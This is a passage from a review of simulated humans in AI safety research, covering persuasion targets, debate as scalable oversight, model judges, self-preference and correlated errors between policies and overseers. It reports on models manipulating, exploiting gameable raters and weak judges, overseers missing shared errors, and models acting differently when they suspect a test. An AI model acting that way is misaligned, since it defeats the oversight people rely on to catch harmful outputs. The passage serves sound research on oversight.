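1. A language model splits the message into separate arguments. It scores how strongly each argument supports the persuader's side (p, from 0 to 1), which belief it concerns, how relevant it is to that belief (r, from 0 to 1), and how much it draws on logic, emotion and authority.
2. The target calculates the argument's force, f = r × φ/3. Here φ is the argument's rhetorical strength, weighted by the target's susceptibility to that kind of rhetoric.
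3. It converts p into a direction, u = 2(p − 0.5), which is 0 for a neutral argument and 1 for a fully supportive one.
4. If u is positive, it multiplies the probability of every combination in which the belief is true by 1 + f × u. If u is negative, it divides by 1 + f × |u| instead. It then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
5. The probability of the main claim changes because the network links it to the other beliefs. A language model reads the new probabilities and writes the target's reply.

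Suppose a target assigns a 50% probability to the belief that short videos reduce attention span. The target assigns the main claim, that social media make people stupid, a probability of 80% if that belief is true and 30% if it is false, which gives 55% overall. The persuader then makes an argument about attention span with f = 0.75 and p = 0.9, so u = 0.8 and the multiplier is 1.6. The odds of the attention belief rise from 1:1 to 1.6:1, a probability of about 62%. The probability of the main claim rises to 0.62 × 0.8 + 0.38 × 0.3, or about 61%.

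### How human the Bayesian target is

GPT-5.4 read conversations with their belief ratings and scored how human the target seemed. The Bayesian target averaged 81 out of 100, real people averaged 80, and two targets that were only prompted language models averaged between 64 and 65. Giving one of these two the network's beliefs in its prompt, without the formula, did not help.

These scores reflect a language model's idea of human behaviour. A second test compared the targets with real people's outcomes, on the social media topic only, and found almost no difference between the targets. Each target started with beliefs similar to a real person's. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error in predicting that person's later beliefs was 0.143 for the Bayesian target and 0.145 for both prompted targets. Predicting them from the later beliefs of another person who had started with similar beliefs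 gave an error of 0.151. Moore and colleagues treat this as a pilot result.

The targets differed more in how they reacted to bad arguments. The researchers compared GPT-5 with a persuader that only repeated that the claim was true, or that it was false. They also checked whether each target was equally easy to persuade in both directions.

| Target | Extra movement from repetition, compared with GPT-5's arguments | Average gap between arguing for and against |
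|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | −0.069 | 0.077 |
| Prompted language model | +0.076 | 0.154 |
| Prompted language model with the network's beliefs | +0.098 | 0.236 |

The prompted targets changed their views more after repetition than after real arguments. In a comparison of six persuaders, the one that only repeated itself came second against the first prompted target and first against the other, ahead of every frontier model. It came last against the Bayesian target. A chatbot trained to persuade the prompted targets might therefore learn to repeat itself.

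The Bayesian target resists bare assertions partly because its formula gives little force to messages with little logic, emotion or authority. People probably resist empty repetition too, but the researchers did not test the repeating persuader on anyone. The formula also does not move beliefs back towards their starting point over time, as happened with many people.

### Deciding whether to rely on an answer

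An assistant can also mislead people by sounding more certain than it should. In an experiment called Rel-A.I., 50 human participants saw the beginning of an AI's answer, worded with strong, moderate or weak certainty, and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer themselves. The questions covered mathematics, algebra, philosophy, religion and law.

In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) repeated the experiment with language models. The table gives the average share of answers that people and three of the smaller models each relied on.

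| | Strong certainty | Moderate certainty | Weak certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87% | 54% | 9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 93% | 77% |
| Mistral 7B | 20% | 14% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10% | 13% | 0% |

None of these models came close to matching how people reacted to certainty. Phi relied on nearly everything, while the other two usually looked the answer up.

People varied much less between subjects, relying on strongly worded answers 90% of the time in mathematics and 83% in law, for example. To see whether stand-ins could reproduce such differences, Wang and Hu also tested larger models, using the probability each assigned to the two choices instead of a single answer. Mistral Small had the lowest error, at 8.3 percentage points. Repeating the human study with the same number of participants would give an expected error of about 3.5 points if each choice were independent. Assuming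 that the subject makes no difference would give an error of 4.6 points, so the best stand-in was less accurate than ignoring the subject.

A useless stand-in can score well on this measure when real effects are small. The smallest Qwen model chose to look up every answer, so it showed no difference between subjects. Its error on this measure was 4.6 points, lower than that of any other model that gave single answers, even though its reliance rates were off by 50 points on average.

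A high correlation can be similarly misleading. Qwen2.5-72B's reliance rates across the 15 combinations of subject and certainty had a rank correlation of 0.87 with people's. But certainty accounts for most of the ranking of the rates, and the model's error on differences between subjects was 19.6 points.

Mistral Small was also 13 points more likely to rely on a strongly worded answer when the AI's stated specialty matched the subject of the question. In the human study, the specialty always matched the question, so its separate effect on people is unknown.

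These results apply to open models with up to 72 billion parameters, and newer models might do better. The original study published only average rates, not individual choices or the wording that went with each question, so Wang and Hu had to reconstruct part of the design.

### Persuasion tests that disagree

Simulated targets are also common in tests of how persuasive a model is. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine published tests on the same fifteen models. In one test, the model tried to persuade a simulated person to eat less meat. In others, it had to write evidence for a false claim, talk a target into donating money, or get the target to say a secret word without noticing. GPT-4.1 mini played the target wherever a test needed one.

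The tests ranked the models very differently, and seven models came first in at least one test. Among the eight tests that gave reliable results, the average rank correlation was 0.25, or 0.29 after adjusting for measurement noise. The smallest models ranked near the bottom in most tests, but for the five frontier models, whose ability to persuade matters most for safety, the average correlation was zero.

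Refusals explain part of the disagreement. The researchers scored a refusal as zero, so a model's score depends on both how often it tries to persuade and how often it succeeds when it tries. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every game involving the secret word and ranked last in that test, so its rank doesn't show how well it would have played. Leaving out refusals and empty replies raised the average correlation from 0.25 to 0.34.

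A model can also decline without openly refusing. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused to write evidence for a false claim, but in 64% of its attempts it corrected the claim instead. When it supported the claim, it persuaded the target 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model. But it supported the claim in only 36% of attempts, so its overall score is about 33%. A model with the median success rate that declined only 12% of the time would score about 55%, despite being less persuasive when it tried.

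When the researchers counted only attempts that supported the false claim, the test's average correlation with the other reliable tests rose from −0.26 to 0.38. Even these attempts may not measure ability alone, since a model might mainly support the claims that are easiest to defend.

The rankings also varied with the task. Five tests involved what the researchers class as rational persuasion, such as arguing for an opinion or improving a text, and their rankings had an average correlation of 0.56 with one another. The three manipulation tests had an average correlation of 0.03 with one another and 0.06 with the other five. Rankings for rational persuasion mostly followed the models' general ability, while some of the most capable models declined to manipulate. With so few tests, this division could be due to chance, and it was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected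 for the 18 groupings they tried.

The rankings sometimes depended on the target. Replacing GPT-4.1 mini with a Claude model in two tests gave similar rankings, with correlations of 0.77 and 0.83. But in the meat test, the rankings for an easily persuaded character and a stubborn one had a correlation of −0.30. Agreement between two prompted models is limited evidence that a ranking would hold for people. For example, repetition alone ranked above most frontier models with both of Moore and colleagues' prompted targets.

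### Manipulation findings that simulated targets can support

Simulated targets are most useful for studying what a model attempts. Google DeepMind also ran its policy conversations with simulated participants, who varied in expertise and resistance. Manipulative cues appeared in 64.5% of replies when the model was instructed to manipulate, 22.3% when it had only a goal, and 1.9% when it was supposed to help the participant decide. The first two figures are more than twice as high as with people, but their order is the same. Akbulut and colleagues attribute the increase to differences in how real and simulated participants talk. They could also use more adversarial instructions when no people were involved, which may have contributed.

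A researcher can use simulated targets to test whether a model will manipulate under some conditions, which tactics it uses, and whether a change in instructions makes them more common. The rates may differ in conversations with people, and a high rate does not mean the tactics work.

Simulation can also show that training will exploit a weakness in the simulated users it targets, as it did with the gameable users in the therapy experiment, but this doesn't show that people share the weakness. Cheng and colleagues provide evidence that people are susceptible to flattering advice about conflicts. So far, there is evidence only that some language models are susceptible to bare repetition.

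Simulated targets do not yet provide good evidence of how many people a model would persuade, which arguments would persuade them, or which of two capable models is more dangerous. They can either overestimate or underestimate the risk. A target that gives in to repetition makes a weak persuader look strong, while one that knows the facts may reject a lie that many people would believe. A low success rate against simulated targets is therefore not evidence that a model is safe.

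Some checks can expose an unsuitable simulated target before an experiment begins. The researcher can give it real people's initial opinions, test it from more than one point of view, and compare its predictions with a baseline that assumes nobody changes their mind. Adding a persuader that only repeats its claim takes little extra work. If repetition changes the target's opinions more than arguments do, its reactions should not be used as a training reward.

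## Language models in place of human judges

A model that can persuade people of false claims is also hard to check. When its developers have to judge whether its answer to a difficult question is correct, the model's own explanation may be the best guide they have. Scalable oversight is the study of methods that let people supervise models that surpass them in knowledge or reasoning.

Testing a supervision method with people takes many hours of their time, so researchers often have a weak model play the limited human and a stronger model play the system being supervised. The weak model's limitations have to resemble a person's, but it has no persona and doesn't need to sound like anyone.

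### Debate and consultancy

In consultancy, one model argues for one answer, and the judge questions it before deciding whether to accept that answer. In debate, two models argue for opposite answers and attack each other's claims, and the judge picks an answer. Researchers usually assign the answers, so a consultant defends the wrong one half the time. Consultancy represents the worst case of ordinary human feedback, in which the rater can tell right from wrong only by listening to the model. Researchers hope that in debate, a lie is harder to defend than the truth because an opponent can expose it.

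*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested both methods on questions about science-fiction stories, typically about 7,000 tokens long. The judge saw the question, two possible answers and the arguments, but not the story. The arguing models had the full story and could quote from it. A tool marked each quotation that matched the text exactly, and judges were told to trust only those. Both methods ran for three rounds, with a total limit of 900 words.

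In the main comparison, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and the same model, this time without the story, picked the most persuasive one. The human judges were 21 paid annotators, whom the researchers selected from a group of 30 because they agreed with one another and explained their decisions well.

| What the judge had | Human accuracy | Model accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
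| Only the question and the two answers | 60% | 48% | 12 points |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% | 24 points |
| Debate | 88% | 76% | 12 points |

A model judge that could read the story scored 92.5%. In an earlier study, people who could read the stories scored 89% on questions of this kind. The model was therefore about as good as people at answering the questions, but worse at working out the answer from other models' arguments.

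### Where human and model judges agree

Human and model judges were both most accurate with debate and least accurate without help, and debate raised accuracy by 28 points for both. Consultancy raised people's accuracy by 18 points but the models' by only 6, so debate's lead over consultancy was 10 points with human judges and 22 with model judges. Compared with consultancy, debate cut errors by nearly half for both, from 22% to 12% for people and from 46% to 24% for models. A study with only model judges would still have found debate most effective, but it would have made consultancy look much less useful than it was for people.

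The consultancy scores show that the model judges could barely tell correct consultants from incorrect ones. Let a be the share of correct consultants that a judge believes, and b the share of incorrect ones. Half of the consultants are correct, so accuracy is (a + 1 − b)/2, and a − b is twice the accuracy minus 1. People believed correct consultants 56 percentage points more often than incorrect ones, compared with only 8 points for the models.

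This comparison may be a little unfair to the models. GPT-4-Turbo picked the arguments it found most persuasive, so the consultants were better prepared to fool a model than a person. People might do worse against arguments that other people picked.

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the arguing models were. More persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate, but more persuasive debaters made it more accurate, because the debater with the correct answer benefited more from the extra skill than its opponent did. These trends matter for training, but they come mainly from model judges. Wen and colleagues found similar evidence for consultancy with people, as their time-limited evaluators approved more wrong answers after the model was trained.

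Human and model judges also differed in how well their confidence matched their accuracy. People judging debates were underconfident. When the researchers discarded judgements made with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and accuracy on those was 94%. GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident with both methods. It sometimes chose an answer with more than 98% confidence, then chose the other when the researchers swapped their order. Sending uncertain cases to a second reviewer could therefore look less useful in simulation than it would be with people.

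Taking the majority answer from several repeated judgements cut the model judge's errors by 19% in debate but did not help in consultancy. Some of the judge's mistakes in debate were random, while a persuasive consultant tended to mislead it the same way each time.

### When the judge can see everything

A good quotation can be enough for a judge whose only problem is that it hasn't read the story. But someone checking a difficult proof can see every line and still be unable to tell whether the proof is correct.

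Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested both kinds of limitation on nine tasks. In three, the judge could not see an article that the debaters could read. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and science questions, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Gemini 1.5 Pro produced the arguments in the main experiments, and the judges ranged from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

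Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks. When the article was hidden from the judge, debate also beat a harder baseline, the judge answering alone. Otherwise, a judge weaker than the debaters gained little or nothing from debate.

The researchers also let the consultant choose which answer to defend, as a model in ordinary use does. The judge was equally convinced by right and wrong choices. If a judge accepts 80% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones, training on its verdicts rewards right and wrong answers equally often. When one debater chose an answer and the other had to oppose it, the judge rejected far more of the wrong choices and only a few more of the right ones.

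This study used no human judges, which makes its weak results for debate hard to interpret. Kenton and colleagues suspect that judging a debate is unfamiliar to language models because developers mostly tune them to answer questions directly. If so, the weak results may be due to the models' inexperience as judges rather than a flaw in debate. People have more practice at listening to two sides of an argument, but that may not help them much when the argument is about advanced mathematics. The researchers recommend human studies to find out.

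### A critic for the judge

More recent work uses debate to produce training rewards. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used programming problems and visual logic puzzles, which have answers that a computer can check. They didn't assign sides:

1. A strong model, the proposer, writes a solution.
2. The same strong model, acting as a critic, says whether it agrees.
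3. The proposer and critic each argue their position over two rounds.
4. A weaker model, which can see the problem and the solution, judges whether the solution is correct.

The comparison was a version of consultancy in which the proposer defended its own solution and there was no critic. The researchers scored the judge with macro-F1, which averages how well it identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones, so a judge that approves everything scores low even if most solutions are correct.

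| Task | Strong model and judge | Problems each solves alone | Change in judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 74% and 65% | +14.0 points |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 68% and 59% | +1.4 points (not significant) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 65% and 52% | −0.2 points (not significant) |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 63% and 13% | +14.0 points |
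| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% and 29% | +15.7 points |

With a simpler prompt, the gain for the first pair was only 7.3 points. In the three pairs where the critic helped, the judge's approval rate for incorrect solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. This kind of improvement is more useful for training, because approving a wrong solution teaches the model to produce more like it. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and later rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

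In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions. The judge also checked the solution much less often once it had the critic's opinion, and tended to summarise that opinion instead of verifying it. Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic has to be better than the judge and that the judge has to check what the critic says. Because both conditions failed in the same two pairs, the study cannot show how much each one matters.

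All five judges were models, and the researchers measured the accuracy of the rewards without training a model on them. The judges' behaviour differed, so it doesn't show whether a person given the same critique would check it or simply trust it. The kind of critique probably matters too. A programmer can quickly run a program on an input that the critic says will break it, but a general complaint about the program's logic takes much longer to check.

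### Judging research proposals

Unlike programs and reading questions, many judgements that developers would like to automate have no correct answer, such as which AI safety research is worth doing. Researchers therefore compare the model's judgements with those of experts, so the model stands in for a skilled judge rather than a limited one.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) reports such a comparison. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored research proposals from 1 to 5. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the proposals in response to questions such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed tests for. Four researchers scored each proposal separately, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores.

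The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher had strong confidence in their judgement of both proposals and had scored them at least two points apart. A model gets the pair right if it prefers the same proposal as that researcher.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. With only 92 pairs, someone guessing at random would usually score between 40% and 60%, so Fable 5 only narrowly beat guessing. The other models did no better than chance, even Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

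The human figure is less direct than the model scores because no people took the finished test. For each proposal, Baig and colleagues randomly picked a score from one of the two researchers who had not discussed the proposal with the researcher who set the answer. They then checked whether the higher-scoring proposal in each pair was the preferred one. This method may underestimate agreement because the two scores in a pair could come from different people, one of whom might mark more generously. For the 50 pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

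However, these pairs were unusually clear-cut. Before discussion, and counting judgments at every level of confidence, researchers agreed on the better of two proposals only 53% of the time. The 77% figure describes experts who had talked to a colleague, which the models had not, on pairs where at least one of the experts had a strong opinion. The result therefore doesn't show that a single expert would beat a model on any given pair of proposals.

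The disagreements among people also had different causes from the models' mistakes. In 17% of the researchers' disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and 21% from different views of what makes research valuable. The models changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 points when the order of the proposals was reversed. They also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, although they were instructed not to focus on this.

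That second habit hurt accuracy when both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs that answered different questions. If the researchers used the same settings for both figures, its overall score of 60% implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that shared a question. Guessing would get about half right, so this suggests that the model was judging by a different standard. Removing the question from the prompt improved the models' accuracy on these pairs by 17 points.

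### Good judgement and expert agreement

A model can disagree with experts and still make good research decisions. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) scored models by the results of their experiments instead of by experts' preferences. On each of eight AI research problems, a model chose which experiments to run and drew conclusions from them, while a separate coding model did the programming. The paper compared the results with the best attempt by a human expert on each problem.

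The experts needed an estimated 2.3 times as much compute for their experiments as Claude Opus 5.5 did to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The slightly older Claude Opus 5 was among the models that scored near chance on TASTE.

The two tests measure different skills. Choosing the next experiment on a fixed problem, with results coming back each time, is easier to learn from feedback than predicting which safety project will matter. The contrast also reflects different standards, since TasteVal measures whether a model's decisions lead to good results, while TASTE measures whether its preferences match people's. A laboratory that wants better experiments can use a model that does well on TasteVal, but a researcher who wants to know how a human reviewer would react needs one that does well on TASTE, and none of the models tested comes close.

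### Different kinds of weakness

A weak model and a limited human judge can be equally accurate for different reasons. In that case, a stronger model would learn different things from trying to persuade each of them.

Missing knowledge is the easiest limitation to reproduce. A researcher can hide the same story from a person and a model, and in the study by Khan and colleagues, the two then ranked the methods in the same order. Replacing an expert with a smaller model is a looser analogy. A small model may recall more facts than most people but be worse at following an argument, while a person who knows little about a subject may still notice a contradiction in an argument.

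Time pressure is harder to imitate. Someone with three minutes to check a long passage decides where to look and skips the rest. A model processes all the text it is given, so researchers have to cut the text or limit how much the model reasons before answering. Cutting the text removes evidence that a hurried person might have found, which is the problem critics found in Wen and colleagues' reading experiment. Limiting the reasoning has unpredictable effects. On TASTE, Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% as its reasoning effort increased, but no other model improved consistently.

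There is also little human data on fatigue. Khan and colleagues gave each judge 47 questions over four weeks, so their study provides little evidence about how well people make their hundredth judgement of a working day. A model that starts each judgement in a new conversation does not get tired. Long transcripts can cause a similar decline, as when GPT-3.5-Turbo became less accurate at judging debates that lasted more than two rounds, but that decline depends on the length of one debate rather than how many the judge has already seen. A tired reviewer might start approving everything, and a model trained on that reviewer's ratings could learn to submit its worst work late in the day. An experiment with a model judge would miss this unless the researcher simulated the reviewer's fatigue.

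Susceptibility to rhetoric is the most misleading of these limitations because people and models are both susceptible, but not necessarily to the same things. Khan and colleagues found that model judges favoured longer arguments even when they were worse, and sometimes believed unverified quotations despite being told not to. In one test, the judge was most accurate when it saw only quotations and least accurate when it saw only arguments, so the debaters' prose helped the side that was wrong. The strict word limit kept length from deciding the debates. Without one, a model trained to win over such a judge might learn to write longer arguments instead of better ones.

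A model judge that is as accurate as people could still be a poor substitute for them, because it could make mistakes on different questions. Suppose a person misjudges 12% of debates and a model misjudges 24%, as in the main comparison. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong on only about 3% of debates (0.12 × 0.24). A debater trained against the model would then earn most of its undeserved wins on questions that the person would have judged correctly. Comparing the two judges' verdicts question by question, on the same transcripts, would show how much their mistakes overlap.

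## When the trained model and its simulated overseer share errors

Comparing a model judge with a person shows whether they make the same mistakes. In a training experiment, it also matters whether the judge shares mistakes with the model it helps to train. The experiment can mislead in opposite directions, depending on which of the three share an error.

A simulated human can raise a false alarm. Suppose a chatbot is trained to persuade a simulated person who changes their mind whenever it repeats a claim, as some prompted models do. The chatbot will learn to repeat itself, and the researcher may report that rewarding persuasion produces manipulation. But if real people ignore mere repetition, the chatbot has only exploited a quirk of the simulation.

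Shared errors can hide a real problem. Suppose the chatbot wrongly treats two medicines as safe to take together. A simulated user built from a similar model may make the same mistake and rate the advice highly, and a third model that searches the transcripts for harm may also miss it. The results would then show a satisfied user and no harmful advice, though a pharmacist would have spotted the error at once.

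A result is circular when it looks confirmed because at least two of the trained model, its rater and its evaluator share errors. A language model that rates answers in place of a human overrates an answer when its score is higher than the answer's true value. Researchers often don't know the true value, so they use an estimate from another model, the evaluator. If the rater and the evaluator both overrate an answer by three points, their scores match and comparing them doesn't reveal the error.

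### The best of 16 answers

Suppose human ratings H of a policy's answers follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A language model standing in for the human raters gives each answer the score S = H + E, where the error E also has mean 0 and variance 1 and is independent of H. The policy writes 16 answers, and the researcher keeps the one that the stand-in scores highest.

The stand-in's scores have a variance of 2, so their standard deviation is about 1.41. The highest of 16 normally distributed values is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning answer has an expected score of 1.77 × 1.41, or about 2.50. Human ratings and errors contribute equally to the variation in scores, so people would rate the winner at about 1.25 on average, and the other 1.25 is error.

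The researcher now uses a second model to check the result. This model's score is also the human rating plus an error with variance 1, but its error has correlation ρ with the stand-in's error. Its average score for the winner will be 1.25 + 1.25ρ.

| Correlation between the two models' errors | Gain the second model reports | Gain people would report |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.88 | 1.25 |
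| 0.8 | 2.25 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 1.25 |

With a correlation of 0.8, the second model seems to confirm 90% of the gain, although only half of the gain is real. Ten more models with the same correlation would still average about 2.25, and their agreement would make the researcher more confident in the wrong number.

Selection still helps in this example, because people prefer the winner to an average answer. But they would rate it at 1.25, compared with 1.77 for a winner chosen by human raters. A study of feedback gaming has a further problem, because the stand-in's errors may be exactly what the researcher is studying. If the stand-in overrates flattery, the winners will be more flattering than the answers people would have picked.

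### Why a check before training can fail

Researchers often compare a stand-in with people before training and proceed if the two agree well. In the example, the stand-in's scores correlate with human ratings at 0.71 across all the answers, but at about 0.48 among the winners from many groups of 16. The stand-in is the same in both cases, but the winners all have high scores, so selection has removed many of the easy comparisons on which the stand-in agreed with people. The remaining scores vary less and are a weaker guide to which answers people would like.

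Rare quirks cause a worse failure. Suppose 1% of the original answers contain a phrase that always makes the stand-in score them highest. A check on 200 answers would include about two of these, too few to lower the measured agreement noticeably. But if the stand-in picks the best answer from each group of 16, a group has a 15% chance of including the phrase, so 15% of the winners will contain it. If the policy learns to copy the winners exactly, the phrase will appear in 15% of its new answers, and then in 92% of the next round's winners. The stand-in would then fail a check on the trained policy's answers, despite having passed one on the original answers.

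Even a later check can miss errors that the trained model and its simulated overseer share if another model does the checking instead of people. The protection a second model gives depends on how much models favour one another's answers and how often they make the same mistakes.

### Models that prefer their own answers

Researchers first noticed the problem when they began using language models to grade other models. It is now usually called self-preference, but Zheng and colleagues called it self-enhancement bias in 2023, as *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) notes.

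Self-preference means a judge favours its own outputs over those of other models. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues showed that models could recognise their own news summaries and favoured them, and Wataoka and colleagues found that judges tend to prefer text they find predictable.

A model may rank its own answer first because it is the best answer, so a high win rate does not prove bias. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by comparing how different judges ranked the same answer. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen each answered 620 questions that doctors had asked in practice. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, which were shown in random order without model names. The measure of bias was the average rank the seven other judges gave an answer, minus the rank given by the model that wrote it.

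On average, judges ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other judges did, out of a possible seven. All eight models favored their own answers, by amounts ranging from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's answers had an average rank of about 1.7 in its own rankings and 4.7 in the other judges' rankings.

The win rate alone is a misleading measure of bias. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competing answers, but the other judges also ranked those answers about second on average, so its measured bias was only 0.97 places. The two Qwen models rarely ranked their own answers first, but they still ranked them higher than the other judges did.

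Common precautions barely reduced the bias. It was 1.26 places when the researchers removed the scoring criteria, and it fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15, when they showed the judges which model had written each answer. Hiding the models' names therefore does not make a judge neutral, probably because the judge responds to style or reasoning that resembles its own. The physicians' review of the answers is incomplete, so it is not yet clear whose rankings are closest to expert opinion.

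Language models used as judges still favour their own outputs when given more specific criteria. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), judges showed this bias even when scoring against a rubric, and it was stronger on outputs they recognised as their own. Predictability did not fully explain the bias. Among the outputs that judges found most predictable, self-preference remained clear in programming but almost vanished in health.

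Using a more capable model may not help. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which more advanced models were no less biased towards their own work and were sometimes more biased.

### When self-preference affects training

In the therapy experiment, the chatbot and its simulated rater both started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so the rater may have favored text like its own. But the rater only compared the chatbot's conversations with one another, so this preference would not change the ranking if it raised every score by the same amount.

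A judge's bias towards the policy's answers would matter if it favoured some of them more than others. For example, a judge that favours predictable text would reward answers typical of the original model and penalise unusual ones, whether or not people liked them. The bias would also matter if the researcher compared the trained policy with a different model, because the judge could then score answers higher for being familiar rather than better.

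Choosing another model from the same family is unlikely to solve this. Ansari and colleagues found that judges ranked their family's answers, including their own, 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. If judges favoured only their own answers, including the other family member should have cut the figure to about half of the 1.22 places measured for self-preference. A rough calculation from the two averages gives a preference of about 1.4 places for a judge's own answers and 1.2 for its relative's, compared with the rankings of judges from other families. Ansari and colleagues say that separating the two preferences would require testing more models per family.

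*Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes earlier studies in which judges favoured models from their own family and models that behaved like them. A judge can also favour a model because that model learned from data generated by the judge or a related model, which is called preference leakage.

Simulated feedback creates many opportunities for shared errors. Naous and colleagues, for instance, used Gemini to generate the private thoughts and scores on which they trained their simulated user. If a researcher trained an assistant against that simulator and then used Gemini as the judge, Gemini's biases would influence both the reward and the final evaluation, even if the assistant and simulator came from other developers. To detect this problem, a researcher has to know where the training data came from as well as which models were used.

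### How often models make the same mistakes

Even a judge that doesn't favor familiar answers may share the policy's factual errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. Models agreed more often if both were accurate, if they came from the same developer, or if they used the same base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) adjusted for accuracy differently and also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

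Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so two models can choose the same one without having learned the error from a common source. People may find that answer tempting too, which would be an advantage in a stand-in, since it needs to make human mistakes. These studies measure how much models resemble one another, but not which of their shared errors people would also make.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied a simple form of oversight in which two models judge whether the same claims are true. They call it false agreement when both accept a false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the rate of false agreement is:

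p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first part is the overlap that would occur by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. The table applies the formula to a policy that accepts 20% of false claims. The error rates are invented, but the correlations are averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured: 0.36 within model families and 0.26 between them.

| Overseer | Overseer's error rate | Correlation | False claims both accept | Policy's errors the overseer misses |
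|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 0 | 4.0% | 20% |
| Same family | 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% | 49% |
| Different family | 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% | 41% |
| Same family, more accurate | 10% | 0.36 | 6.3% | 32% |

Choosing an overseer from a different model family helps a little in this example, but choosing a more accurate one helps more. Measurements across 15 open-weight models and five datasets also showed a small benefit from changing families, with average false agreement of 9.8% within families and 8.9% between them. The benefit disappeared with a second way of reading the models' judgements, which gave 8.4% within families and 8.9% between them. False agreement for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%.

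These family comparisons used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's judgement from its internal activity instead of its written answer. The models also judged fixed claims, whereas during training an overseer judges text written by another model. Gorbett and colleagues suggest that errors may be more correlated when the overseer judges such text.

Training can make the missed errors harder to notice. Suppose the policy makes 200 mistakes and an overseer from the same model family misses 98 of them. If training removes the 102 mistakes that the overseer catches, the policy improves, but the overseer will then agree with it completely even though 98 mistakes remain.

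Larger panels offer less protection than their size suggests. Gorbett and colleagues cite a study by Kohli in which nine frontier judges provided only about two votes' worth of independent information.

Researchers can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues paired each claim with its opposite, for example "61 is less than 72" with "61 is greater than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, this check caught between 30% and 78% of the false agreements in written answers. It missed cases where both models consistently accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, as they would if they firmly held the same misconception.

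The researchers also trained a detector to rank the claims that both models accepted by how likely they were to be false. On familiar datasets, it ranked a false claim above a true one 82% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On new datasets, this fell to 64–66%. Such a detector could help a researcher decide which answers people should check first, but it could not replace human checking.

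### Whether models recognise simulated users

Errors can also come from the policy itself, which might behave differently because it detects that the user is simulated. A test could then show good behaviour that disappears with real users, or bad behaviour that the policy treats as harmless because nobody is affected.

Simulated users give many signs that they are not real people. In an example from *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, a simulated customer gives a full name, email address, order number and order date in one message, while a real customer asks for help with a return "under Sarah". *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) describes how simulated users more generally tend to slip back into writing like an assistant, with long, polite messages full of explanation. According to *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness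 of Language Models* (2025), earlier research by Needham and colleagues identified unusually formal interactions as one sign that a conversation is a test.

Researchers have mostly studied whether models recognise tests in general, so the evidence about simulated users is indirect. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that controlled robots, including on hazardous tasks. Among episodes with visible reasoning, the models suspected a test in 19% of those where they responded once and 6% of those where they controlled the robot step by step. Most of these cases came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of those where it did not.

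Suspicion may not explain the difference, because the more obvious tests may also have had more obvious dangers. Suspicion also did not always make the model safer. In one episode, the model reasoned that the test probably required it to pour a liquid, and poured it. The models also rarely remarked that their surroundings were simulated, although the camera images did not look real. A clue that seems obvious to a researcher may therefore have little effect on a model.

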